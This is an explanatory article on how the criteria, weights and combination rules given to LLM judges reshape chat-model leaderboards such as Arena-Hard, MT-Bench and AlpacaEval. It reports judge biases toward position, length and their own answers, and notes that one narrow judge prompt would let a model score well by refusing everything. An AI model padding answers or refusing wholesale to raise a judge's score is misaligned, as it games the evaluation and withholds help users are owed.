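# How the criteria given to LLM judges change which chat models rank highest

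## How a judge's prompt becomes a ranking of models

Chat-model leaderboards rank language models by how well they answer open-ended requests, such as explaining a tax rule or repairing a program. These requests have no answer key, so many leaderboards use another language model, the LLM judge, to grade the answers. The judge receives a question, one or two answers from the models being ranked (the candidate models), and a prompt with instructions for judging the answers. It returns a score or a preference. The rubric is the part of the prompt that describes what makes an answer good, and each quality it names, such as relevance or safety, is a criterion.

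A leaderboard of this kind starts from a fixed set of test questions, which every candidate model answers. The judge model reads the answers along with the rubric and gives a verdict on each question. A program then combines each candidate's verdicts into one number and sorts the candidates by that number. The rubric therefore affects the ranking only through hundreds of verdicts on each model, and several other decisions also affect how those verdicts become a ranking.

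### Scoring one answer or comparing two

Suppose one test question is "Can I freeze cooked rice?" Answer A reads: "Yes. Cool it within an hour, freeze it in a sealed bag and eat it within a month." Answer B reads: "Yes, and it makes a handy side dish on busy evenings. Spread it on a tray to cool, pack it in flat bags, and reheat it until it steams."

In single-answer grading, the judge sees the question with answer A alone and might give it 8 out of 10. In a separate call, it might also give B an 8. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees both answers at once and picks the better one or declares a tie. It might slightly prefer B for its advice on reheating, a difference too small to show in whole-number scores. The rubric can change that verdict. A judge told to reward brevity has a reason to choose A, while one told to look for missing information could choose either, since A leaves out the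 reheating advice and B leaves out the time limits.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, pointed out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single scores avoid that growth, but they can miss fine differences and are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. *WB ELO*, a technical note on the WildBench benchmark, puts the cost at about $15 for each pair of models and $5 for each model scored on its own, or roughly $18,000 against $250 for 50 models. WildBench chose the cheaper single scores and built "virtual" comparisons from them, in which the model with the higher score on a question wins that question. Comparing every candidate with one fixed baseline model also saves money, because the number of comparisons then grows only in proportion to the number of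 candidates.

### Why LLM judges came into use in 2023

Most tests in use before 2023 were multiple-choice or short-answer, and they were poor measures of how pleasant or useful a chat assistant was. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training, with Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on conversations. The models scored 47.0 and 52.1 on the multiple-choice test MMLU. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 graded each reply out of ten, they averaged 2.61 and 6.39. Human raters could also see the difference, but they were slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics, which measure overlap with a reference text, were of little use on questions with many good answers.

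Researchers justified using a model instead by showing that it agreed with people. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 raters, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models, and compared them with GPT-4's verdicts. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties and verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places. These exclusions removed more than a third of the votes behind the GPT-4 figure. With everything included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans, compared with 33% for random choice.

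Agreement also depended on the gap between the two models, rising from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. Neighbours on a leaderboard are closely matched, so the judge was least reliable when deciding their order.

These results are for GPT-4 in 2023 and are now dated. More recently, Arena, which runs a large leaderboard of human votes, reports that a scoring model trained on millions of those votes predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Prompting a strong chat model to act as a judge evidently still doesn't capture everything voters like.

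Zheng and colleagues also acknowledged that their method emphasised helpfulness but largely neglected safety, and that it combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single score. They expected that changing the prompt would let judges assess safety, and that scoring those qualities separately would give a fuller evaluation.

The same work described three biases that designers have tried to correct ever since. A judge with position bias favours an answer because of its place in the prompt, most often first. A judge with length bias favours longer answers even when they are no clearer or more accurate. A judge with self-preference bias favours its own answers.

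The evidence for the three biases was uneven. When shown two very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 reached the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. To test for length bias, the researchers padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but the researchers thought they had too little data to determine whether the models favored their own answers.

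### The Arena-Hard procedure

Arena-Hard is a widely used pairwise benchmark whose steps are public. Li, Chiang and colleagues (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024) started with 200,000 requests that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models. A language model scored each request on seven qualities, including specificity and the need for technical accuracy. The researchers then drew 500 test questions from the high-scoring groups of requests.

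Each candidate answers the 500 questions, and the judge compares each answer with the baseline model's answer to the same question. The original baseline was GPT-4-0314, and the usual judge was GPT-4-Turbo. Version 2.0, which Yorke describes in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), uses o3-mini as the baseline for its hard questions and Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 as the judge. Other researchers choose their own baseline, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025).

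The judge first writes its own answer to the question. It then compares the two answers using the rubric, explains its reasoning, and ends with one of five labels: A significantly better, A slightly better, tie, B slightly better, or B significantly better. The program runs every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers to offset position bias, so 500 questions produce 1,000 verdicts per candidate.

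Arena-Hard gives the labels different weights. Yorke notes that "significantly better" counts as three wins for the preferred model, "slightly better" counts as one, and a tie counts as half a win for each side. On the rice question, a candidate that wrote answer B might get "slightly better" in one order and "tie" in the other, for a total of one and a half wins to the baseline's half.

Counting strong wins and losses three times can change a model's win rate considerably. Suppose a candidate has 100 strong wins, 350 slight wins, 100 ties, 250 slight losses and 200 strong losses. If every win counts once, it has 450 wins and 450 losses, a win rate of 50%. Under Arena-Hard's rule, it has 300 + 350 + 50 = 700 wins and the baseline has 600 + 250 + 50 = 900, so its win rate is 700/1,600, or 43.75%. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the post that introduced Arena-Hard,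 explains the rule on the grounds that punishing big losses more than small ones separates the models better.

### From verdicts to strengths

Arena-Hard then fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each model *i* a single strength, θ*ᵢ*, and ties the chance of a win to the difference between two strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

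The program searches for the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. Only the differences between strengths affect these probabilities, so the baseline's strength can be set to 0. A candidate with strength 0.8 then beats the baseline with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 1/1.449, or about 69%. A candidate with strength 0 wins half the time, which is why the baseline's score on the leaderboard is always 50.0.

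The formula also gives odds for pairs that the judge never compared. On the first Arena-Hard leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4 and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 46.8, both against GPT-4-0314. Those scores correspond to strengths of 0.42 and −0.13. The difference of 0.55 implies that Opus would get about 63% of the wins against Sonnet, counted under the triple-counting rule rather than one per question.

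When every candidate meets only the baseline, the plain fit ranks them in the same order as their raw win rates. The invented candidate above gets a strength of ln(700/900) = −0.25, which converts back to 43.75%. The fit becomes useful when candidates face different opponents, because a win over a strong opponent then raises the fitted score more than a win over a weak one. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Japanese–English translation, reports both the fitted score and the raw win rate for that reason.

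There is also more than one way to turn a preference into a win. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares three rules for judge preferences scored from 0 to 1. The first counts anything above 0.5 as a full win. The second treats scores from 0.475 to 0.525 as ties. The third adds up the preferences as they are, so 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a win. The third rule gave the most accurate rankings.

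Finally, the Arena-Hard program draws 100 random samples from the comparisons, refits the model to each, and reports the spread as a 95% interval. Claude 3 Opus's score of 60.4 had an interval from 57.1 to 62.8. The interval measures how much the score depends on which comparisons were sampled. All 100 refits use the same judge and rubric, so the interval doesn't measure how much the score would change with different ones.

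### Where a designer's choices enter

Almost every step above could have gone another way, and for most of them a published alternative exists.

| Step | Arena-Hard's original choice | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 hard, mostly technical user requests | 80 hand-written two-turn questions (MT-Bench) |
| Format | Comparison with a baseline | A score out of ten for each reply (MT-Bench) |
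| Baseline model | GPT-4-0314 | o3-mini (version 2.0) |
| Judge model | GPT-4-Turbo | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 (version 2.0) |
| Rubric | Several qualities, one overall verdict | Accuracy ahead of helpfulness (Yorke) |
| Output | Own answer, reasoning, then a label | The label alone (Yorke) |
| Answer order | Both orders, each verdict counted | A win only if both orders agree (Zheng and colleagues) |
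| Counting | A strong preference is three wins | Preferences summed as they are (*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*) |
| Style | No adjustment | Length and formatting in the fit (Li and colleagues) |

Some of these choices change the ranking even when the rubric stays the same. When LMSYS ran Arena-Hard with Claude 3 Opus as the judge instead of GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet's score rose from 46.8 to 63.6. An older GPT-4 version, gpt-4-0613, led the open model Yi-34B by 37.9 to 23.1 under GPT-4-Turbo but trailed it by 30.6 to 46.6 under Claude 3 Opus. This is partly because the two judges used the labels differently. Claude 3 Opus rarely called an answer "significantly better" and treated errors in code and mathematics as minor, while GPT-4-Turbo penalized them heavily. A judge's severity affects the scores more than usual here because the scoring rule counts strong verdicts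 three times.

Adjusting for style after the judging can have the same effect, even though the verdicts stay the same. When Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B to explain things in as much detail as possible, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. They then added answer length and the density of headings, bold text and lists as variables in the Bradley–Terry fit, to estimate what the verdicts would be if all answers had the same style. After this adjustment, the detailed version scored 39.8, below the ordinary version's 41.7.

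In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) varied parts of the Arena-Hard procedure one at a time with a single judge. The baseline model and the judge's prompt template had the largest effects. Replacing the carefully filtered questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians barely changed the ranking. But besides the rubric, the template also determines whether the judge writes its own answer first and which labels it may use. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard differ in nearly every row of the table, so a model ranking higher on one than on the other is not evidence about their rubrics. To isolate a rubric's effect, an experimenter has to change only the criteria and keep the same answers, judge, baseline and counting rule.

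## What the widely used judge prompts ask for

The criteria in a judge's prompt usually take up only a few sentences. The best-known prompts are public and list different criteria. When two prompts use the same word, they often define it differently.

### MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2

Zheng and colleagues wrote several judge prompts for MT-Bench in 2023. In the general one, they tell the judge to choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better, considering "factors such as" helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They don't define these factors. "Such as" also leaves the list open, so a judge could mark an answer down for being rude or dangerous and still be following the prompt.

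The pairwise prompt includes an instruction not to let length affect the verdict, although answers with more depth and detail are usually longer. The prompt for scoring a single answer out of ten lists the same six factors but omits that instruction.

For mathematics and reasoning questions, the prompts list only correctness and helpfulness as criteria, and the judge either solves the problem first or receives a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this approach on ten mathematics questions, showing the answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, in 6 when it solved the problem first, and in 3 when it had the reference answer. The last two prompts name the same criteria, so the criteria can't explain the drop from 6 to 3. The criteria and the procedure both changed between the default prompt and the other two, so the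 test can't separate their effects on the drop from 14 to 6.

AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark that compares each candidate's answers with those from GPT-4-Turbo. Its judge prompt, which *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* reprints, is vaguer still. The judge evaluates the "quality and relevance" of two outputs and selects the best one "from a human perspective". An opening message adds that the leaderboard should reflect the "most accurate" answers and the ones people prefer. In the standard version, the judge replies with a single letter and cannot declare a tie. The prompt doesn't explain what people prefer, so the judge has to rely on what it learned in training.

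### Arena-Hard's definitions

The original Arena-Hard prompt, which LMSYS released in April 2024, does define its main terms. After writing its own answer and correcting any mistakes in the two it has received, the judge considers whether they are "helpful, relevant, and concise":

- A helpful answer "correctly responds to the prompt or follows the instructions". If the request is ambiguous, asking the user to clarify counts as more helpful than guessing.
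- In a relevant answer, every part connects closely to the question or suits it.
- A concise answer is clear and not wordy.

The judge then considers creativity and novelty "when needed", and finally looks for important information that the answers leave out.

The prompt lists these criteria in order but doesn't specify how much each should count, which matters because some of them conflict. In the rice example, one judge could prefer answer A for being concise and another could prefer answer B for its reheating advice, and both would be following the prompt. The judge also has to decide for each question whether creativity counts at all, because the prompt includes it only "when needed."

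Version 2.0, from 2025, has 500 hard questions and 250 creative-writing requests, with a separate judge prompt for each set. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) prints both. The prompt for hard questions keeps the original wording. The creative-writing prompt drops the step in which the judge writes its own answer but keeps the same criteria, so a judge comparing two poems still checks them for mistakes and wordiness and considers creativity only "when needed".

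Even so, the two sets of questions produce very different rankings. After adjustment for style, o3-mini with high reasoning effort leads Gemma 3 27B 66.1 to 12.0 on the hard questions but trails it 55.5 to 68.8 on creative writing. The questions, the baseline model and the judge's procedure all differ between the two sets, but both prompts use the same criteria, so the criteria cannot explain the difference in rankings.

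A score labeled "Arena-Hard" can come from a different rubric. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) includes an "Arena Hard v2.0 Evaluation Rubric" under which the judge rates a single piece of writing for creativity, relevance and language quality, each on a strict scale from 1 to 10. An adequate but unoriginal piece should get a 4 or 5. The rubric does not mention conciseness or factual mistakes, and creativity always counts. Its scores are not comparable with win rates from the benchmark's own prompt.

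### Prompts that name safety

None of the prompts above has a safety criterion, that is, one that asks whether an answer could cause harm. Feuer and colleagues added one when they rewrote the Arena-Hard prompt in 2024 to study how judges weigh different qualities. Their template has five criteria:

- **Correctness:** the facts are right, and the answer follows every instruction, including those on style, formatting and role-play.
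- **Completeness:** the answer contains everything its audience needs to understand it. If the user names no audience, the judge should assume an average adult.
- **Safety:** if a full answer would break a law or might hurt someone, the assistant should respond "only to the safe parts" of the request.
- **Conciseness:** the answer does not ramble or include unnecessary details.
- **Style:** the writing is varied and creative, avoids long lists and stock introductions, and has a friendly, conversational tone.

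The judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, with a short reason, and then an overall verdict. Under the template, the judge must not write its own answer, favour longer responses or mix criteria. The template has no rule for combining the five verdicts into the overall one.

The safety criterion describes a partial refusal, in which the assistant declines the dangerous part of a request and answers the rest. It does not address over-refusal, where an assistant declines a harmless request. A judge could still penalise over-refusal under the completeness criterion.

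Yorke's accuracy-first rubric from 2026 has three criteria. Correctness is primary, while helpfulness and safety are "constraints". The prompt instructs the judge to give the lower rating to an answer that is more helpful but less correct. It has no matching instruction about safety, so the judge must decide how to rate a correct but harmful answer. The judge discusses all three criteria but returns only one verdict.

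*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* also has its own general prompt, which its researchers used in training models. The judge should first check how closely the answer follows the instruction, and "then consider its helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail, harmlessness, etc." Harmlessness, another name for safety, comes last in this list of secondary qualities.

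| Prompt | Year | Criteria named | Safety named? | Criteria scored apart? | Weights stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, general | 2023 | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail | No | No | No |
| MT-Bench, mathematics and reasoning | 2023 | Correctness, helpfulness | No | No | No |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 2023 | Quality, relevance | No | No | No |
| Arena-Hard, original | 2024 | Helpfulness, relevance, conciseness; creativity and novelty "when needed"; mistakes; missing information | No | No | No |
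| Arena-Hard 2.0, hard questions | 2025 | Same as the original | No | No | No |
| Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing | 2025 | Same as the original | No | No | No |
| Five-criterion template (Feuer and colleagues) | 2024 | Correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness, style | Yes | Yes, plus an overall verdict | No |
| Accuracy-first rubric (Yorke) | 2026 | Correctness, helpfulness, safety | Yes | No | Priorities, no numbers |
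| General prompt (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*) | 2026 | Following the instruction; then helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail, harmlessness | Yes | No | Priorities, no numbers |
| Creative-writing rubric (*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*) | 2026 | Creativity, relevance, language quality | No | Yes | No |

### The same fault under different names

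Suppose the user had asked for the rice advice in three bullet points, and a candidate wrote an accurate paragraph instead. Arena-Hard's definitions would count this against helpfulness, which includes following instructions, while the five-criterion template would count it against correctness. MT-Bench's general prompt mentions instructions in its opening lines but not among its six factors, so it is unclear which factor would cover the mistake. An AlpacaEval judge would presumably count it against quality.

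Factual accuracy overlaps with other criteria too. Arena-Hard defines a helpful answer as one that responds "correctly", so a factual mistake makes an answer less helpful, but the judge must also look for mistakes in a separate step. MT-Bench lists both accuracy and helpfulness without explaining whether a wrong answer can still be helpful. Depending on the prompt, a low helpfulness score could therefore mean that an answer was false, ignored an instruction, or was just of little use.

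Creativity is one of MT-Bench's six factors. The five-criterion template puts it under style, along with vocabulary, sentence structure and tone. An original answer in a stiff tone and a friendly answer full of clichés could therefore get the same style verdict, and the verdict wouldn't show which fault the judge had found.

Separate criteria in a rubric can still measure the same thing. Answer B's lack of time limits makes it incomplete under the five-criterion template and could also make it unsafe, because rice that cools too slowly can cause food poisoning. The template also includes a note under both correctness and conciseness that short answers typically score higher, so an answer can get credit twice for being short. Feuer and colleagues treat correctness as a measure of honesty, which puts instruction-following under honesty, but in the set of answer-key tests they assembled for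 the same study, instruction-following represents helpfulness.

Some prompts avoid the overlap by having the judge assess one quality and ignore the rest. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0*, a page of documentation for Amazon's cloud service, includes a judge prompt for instruction-following alone. The judge must ignore factual accuracy, writing quality and whether the response is appropriate. An answer that includes more than the user requested still passes. So does a purely evasive one that offers not even a partial answer, so a model could score well here by refusing everything. Under the general prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, however, an answer with more than the user asked for has not followed the instruction precisely, so even a criterion with a narrow name needs a definition.

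### Rubrics written for one question

All the rubrics so far are general, meaning the judge applies the same criteria to every question in a set. A question-specific rubric lists what a good answer to one question should contain. For the rice question, it might include "Advises cooling the rice within an hour" and "Advises reheating the rice until it steams". Answer A meets only the first criterion and answer B only the second. The person who writes the rubric decides what completeness means, so the judge no longer has to.

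*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) used this approach in a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems. Experts wrote rubrics for 528 of them, with a median of six criteria each. The rest have a single exact answer. The guidelines require each criterion to make sense without the reference answer. "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" is acceptable, while "Calculates the length of side AB" is not, because the judge would have to work out the length itself.

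The GIM judge gives each criterion a score *s* from 0 to 1 and reports its confidence *c* in that score, also from 0 to 1. A program then computes the score for the whole answer, where *n* is the number of criteria:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i c_i$$

Every criterion has the same stated weight. However, the score is the sum divided by the number of criteria, not by the total confidence, so lower confidence reduces the score. An answer that meets all six criteria gets 1 if the judge is certain about all of them, but 5.5/6, or about 0.92, if the judge's confidence is 0.5 on one.

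Question-specific rubrics can also give criteria different weights. For *LEXRUBRIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had legal experts write 12,337 criteria for 649 questions about Chinese law, an average of 19 per question. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for faults such as misleading advice. The judge decides only whether each criterion applies. A program adds up the points for those that do and divides the sum by the highest possible total.

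For example, a question might have criteria worth 10, 6 and −8 points, for a maximum score of 16. An answer that earns the 10 points but not the 6 scores 10/16, or 62.5%. If it also contains the fault worth −8, it scores 2/16, or 12.5%. A general rubric with no stated weights would leave the size of that penalty to the judge.

Chen and colleagues also sorted their criteria into six groups to compare models on qualities such as accuracy or completeness across all the questions. One group, ethics and safety, covers unlawful, misleading and overconfident advice. It contains 500 criteria, about 4% of the total. All but 11 of them belong to questions based on real requests for legal advice, where someone might act on the answer, rather than to exam-style questions.

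This precision takes a lot of money and work. Chen and colleagues began with 872 questions and had three experts work on each, which cost about $154,000 in total, or $177 per question. Patel and colleagues report about 11 hours of work on each GIM problem, including writing and checking it.

A language model can write the rubrics for much less, but the evidence that this works well is weak. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4-Turbo wrote a short checklist of yes-or-no questions for each AlpacaEval request, and the judge used it to compare answers from three models. The researchers counted the requests on which the judge's preferences were inconsistent, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The checklist reduced these cases from 68 to 64 when the judge gave only its choice, but increased them from 153 to 177 when the judge explained its reasoning first. The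 researchers suspected that the checklists were too coarse to capture small differences between answers.

### Designs in use in late 2026

Researchers still use Arena-Hard's 2024 wording. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from preferences, reprints the prompt among its evaluation materials, and Yorke ran it again in October 2026. But researchers often change the rest of the setup. *SPARD* (2026) reports win rates on the creative-writing questions with GPT-4o as the judge and o1 as the baseline, whereas the published leaderboard uses Gemini 2.0 Flash as the baseline for them.

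AlpacaEval is now more a tool than a current ranking. *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry by the software vendor Klu, dates the official leaderboard's last update to December 27, 2024, so the leaderboard includes no models from 2025 or 2026. The software gained a GPT-4.1 judge option in August 2025, but the developers' package page, tatsu-lab's *alpaca eval*, lists a GPT-4-Turbo judge as the default for version 2.

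Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* provides general rubrics as templates for scoring one answer or comparing two. The templates list criteria and describe what each score means. For long-form writing, *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) uses the Arena-Write prompt, whose numbered criteria include writing quality, creativity, specific detail and tone. The prompt briefly defines each one, but the judge returns only an overall verdict, using the same five labels as Arena-Hard.

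Benchmarks for both general reasoning and specialist work now use question-specific rubrics. GIM's leaderboard, published in August 2026, covers 22 models, and Chen and colleagues tested 18 on their legal questions. In both benchmarks, the judge scores each criterion separately and a program combines the scores.

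## How weights and combination rules can reverse an order

When a judge scores each criterion separately, the designer still has to choose a rule for combining the scores. The usual rule is a weighted sum. If a model scores *s<sub>j</sub>* on criterion *j*, and that criterion has weight *w<sub>j</sub>*, the model's total is

$$S = \sum_j w_j s_j$$

The stated weights are the importance that the rubric assigns to each criterion. They normally add up to 1, so a plain average of four criteria gives each a weight of 0.25. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building country rankings, points out that equal weighting is also a choice of weights, and that any such choice is a value judgement.

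The order of two models, A and B, depends only on the difference between their totals:

$$S_A - S_B = \sum_j w_j\,(s_{A,j} - s_{B,j})$$

Each criterion contributes its weight times the gap between the two models' scores on it. A criterion on which all models score the same therefore cannot affect their order, however large its weight. A criterion's effective weight, meaning how much it moves the ranking, depends on the models' scores as well as its stated weight.

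A rank reversal occurs when changing only the rubric or the combination rule switches the order of two models. With a weighted sum, new weights can reverse two models only if each leads on at least one criterion, because a model that leads or ties on every criterion cannot have a lower total under any set of weights.

### One set of scores, three winners

Suppose a judge gives three invented models these average scores out of ten:

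| Model | Helpfulness | Relevance | Creativity | Safety | Mean without safety | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 8.367 | 7.775 |
| B | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 7.600 | 8.075 |
| C | 7.5 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 8.233 | 8.050 |

Model A ranks first if the rubric leaves out safety, but if all four criteria count equally, B ranks first and A last. The designer could also exclude every model that scores below 7 on safety and rank the rest by their other three scores, which would remove A and put C first.

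To find where the order changes, give safety the weight *w* and the mean of the other three criteria the weight 1 − *w*. If one model leads by *g* on that mean and its rival leads by *h* on safety, they tie when

$$w = \frac{g}{g+h}$$

Model A leads C by 0.133 on average across the other criteria and trails it by 1.5 on safety, so they tie when safety's weight is 0.133/1.633, or about 0.08. C leads B by 0.633 on average across the other criteria and trails it by 2.0 on safety, so they tie when safety's weight is 0.633/2.633, or about 0.24. Model A therefore wins when safety's weight is below about 0.08, C wins from there to about 0.24, and B wins above that. Equal weighting gives safety a weight of 0.25, just above the second threshold, and B leads C by 0.025 points.

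A designer can also change the winner by adding a criterion that nearly duplicates another. Suppose the rubric lists creativity and novelty separately, and the judge gives each model a novelty score equal to its creativity score. With five equal weights, safety's weight falls to 0.2 and creativity effectively counts twice. C now leads B by 8.24 to 7.86. The OECD handbook calls this double counting.

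Many rubrics state no weights. For these, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* naming a winner only if it wins under every weighting the rubric allows. Their test computes the smallest and largest possible difference between two totals, and the rubric settles the order only if both have the same sign. If each weight in the example can be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, B always beats A by at least 0.04. But B's margin over C runs from −0.38 to 0.42, so the rubric doesn't determine which of them is better.

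LLM judges often pick a winner even when the rubric doesn't specify how to trade one criterion off against another. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol such a rubric and 200 pairs of answers in which each answer was better on at least one criterion, showing it every pair in both orders. It picked a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of those it didn't state the trade-off behind its choice.

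### How the test questions dilute a criterion

The scores in the example are averages over all the questions, but some criteria matter on only a few of them. Suppose 10 of 500 questions invite a harmful answer, and all models score alike on safety on the other 490. If one model scores 5 points higher than another on safety on those ten questions, its average safety score is higher by 5 × 10/500, or 0.1. At a weight of 0.25, that adds 0.025 to its total, which is as much as B's lead over C. The other model could cancel this out by scoring 0.1 higher on helpfulness on every question.

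Question-specific rubrics can dilute a criterion in the same way. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, scores each report by the share of available points it earns, then averages the scores with every task weighted equally. If safety criteria carried half the points on 10 of 500 tasks and appeared nowhere else, safety would make up 1% of the final score.

Ordinary conversations may rarely show differences in safety. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people chose their own topics and compared 28 models in pairs. They declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", but in only 10% when choosing an overall winner. The researchers thought that the models might have become similar in safety, or that the conversations didn't bring out the differences. They recommended testing safety with specialised scenarios.

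One way to avoid dilution is to measure safety on its own questions. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 57 safety datasets and combined each model's safety score with a separate capability score. If the designer in the example scored safety on the ten risky questions alone, the 5-point lead would add 1.25 to the total instead of 0.025. But that contribution would rest on only ten answers from each model.

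### Rescaling changes the effective weights

In the three-model example, the safety scores span 3.5 points and the relevance scores span 0.5. With equal weights of 0.25, two models' weighted scores can differ by up to 0.875 points on safety and 0.125 on relevance.

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) illustrates the same effect with a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the other two and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for about 78% of the variance in the dean's index, and teaching and administration for about 11% each.

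A common remedy is to rescale each criterion so that the lowest-scoring model gets 0 and the highest gets 1. In the example, the equally weighted means then become 0.625 for A, 0.457 for C and 0.318 for B, reversing the original order. Rescaling has the same effect as dividing each criterion's weight by its range. On the original scale, relevance now has 54% of the weight and safety has 8%, so a difference of half a point in relevance counts as much as a difference of 3.5 points in safety.

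The rescaled scores also depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose a weak model D is added, with scores of 3.0 for helpfulness, 3.0 for relevance, 8.0 for creativity and 7.0 for safety. D comes last, but it widens the ranges for helpfulness and relevance, so A's rescaled leads on those criteria shrink. C now scores 0.794, B 0.692 and A 0.625, which moves A from first to third even though its answers haven't changed.

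Another method, the z-score, measures how many standard deviations each score lies from the mean. *Dynaboard* (2021), which describes a leaderboard for language-processing models, found that z-scores could produce odd rankings when one model was an outlier. On a test of logical inference between sentences, the model T5 ranked below a program that always gave the most common answer. T5's accuracy was about twice as high, but it used far more memory than the other models.

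The judge can also spread its scores more widely on some criteria than on others. Answers that meet one criterion might score 8 points higher than answers that don't, while the gap might be only 2 points on a criterion the judge finds harder to check. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this gap the reward gain in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, and show that a criterion's influence is its stated weight times its gain. If the two criteria have equal weights, the first therefore counts four times as much as the second.

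When Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale scores from Mistral-7B, a small judge model, so that the gains were equal, the share of answer groups it ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This happened partly because dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain also magnifies their random errors. Designers who equalise effective weights may therefore give more influence to the criteria that the judge assesses worst.

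### Averages, floors and strict priority

Each way of combining scores makes an assumption about how much of one quality can make up for a lack of another.

| Rule | Winner in the example | Assumption about trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | A, C or B, depending on safety's weight | A point on one criterion always buys the same amount of another |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | C, by 8.027 to B's 8.026 | A point is worth more on a criterion where the model is weak |
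| Safety floor of 7, then the mean of the rest | C | Nothing makes up for a score below the floor, and extra safety above it earns nothing |
| Strict priority for safety | B | Any lead in safety outweighs everything else |

In a weighted mean, the ratio of two weights determines how much a gain on one criterion offsets a loss on the other. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.4 and safety 0.2, one point of helpfulness makes up for two points of safety. This is a problem when one criterion is essential. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested for this problem by editing a model's answers to 300 medical cases and scoring them with a weighted sum. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points, while mentioning an additional concrete item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3. An answer with both changes could therefore score higher than the original despite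 lacking its key advice.

The researchers then grouped the same criteria so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in that group. Mentioning the extra item now lowered the score by 0.3 points, less than the change of about one point from paraphrasing an answer.

The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, which penalises low scores more than an ordinary average does. Li, Han and colleagues had a similar aim when they ranked models by their distance from perfect scores in both safety and capability. A model that scores 0.75 on both has the same average as one that scores 1.0 and 0.5, but the distance rule gives the first 0.75 and the second about 0.65.

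With a floor, high scores on other criteria can't make up for a score below the minimum, but the floor's level matters as much as a weight does. In the example, a floor of 6 or lower leaves A in first place, one above 6 and up to 7.5 puts C first, and one above 7.5 and up to 9.5 leaves only B. Small differences near the floor can also have large effects. With a floor of 7, A would be excluded if its safety score were 6.9 but would rank first if it were 7.0.

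A floor can apply to each answer instead of to a model's average. A model that scores 0 for safety on ten dangerous questions and 10 on the other 490 averages 9.8, so it passes a floor of 7 on the average. Under the veto rule in *CARE* (2026), a method for training models with rubrics, an answer that breaks any hard constraint gets a total score of zero. If those ten answers get zero, a model that would otherwise score 8.4 on every question loses about 0.17 points from its average. That is more than the 0.025 in the earlier example, but it still might not change the ranking.

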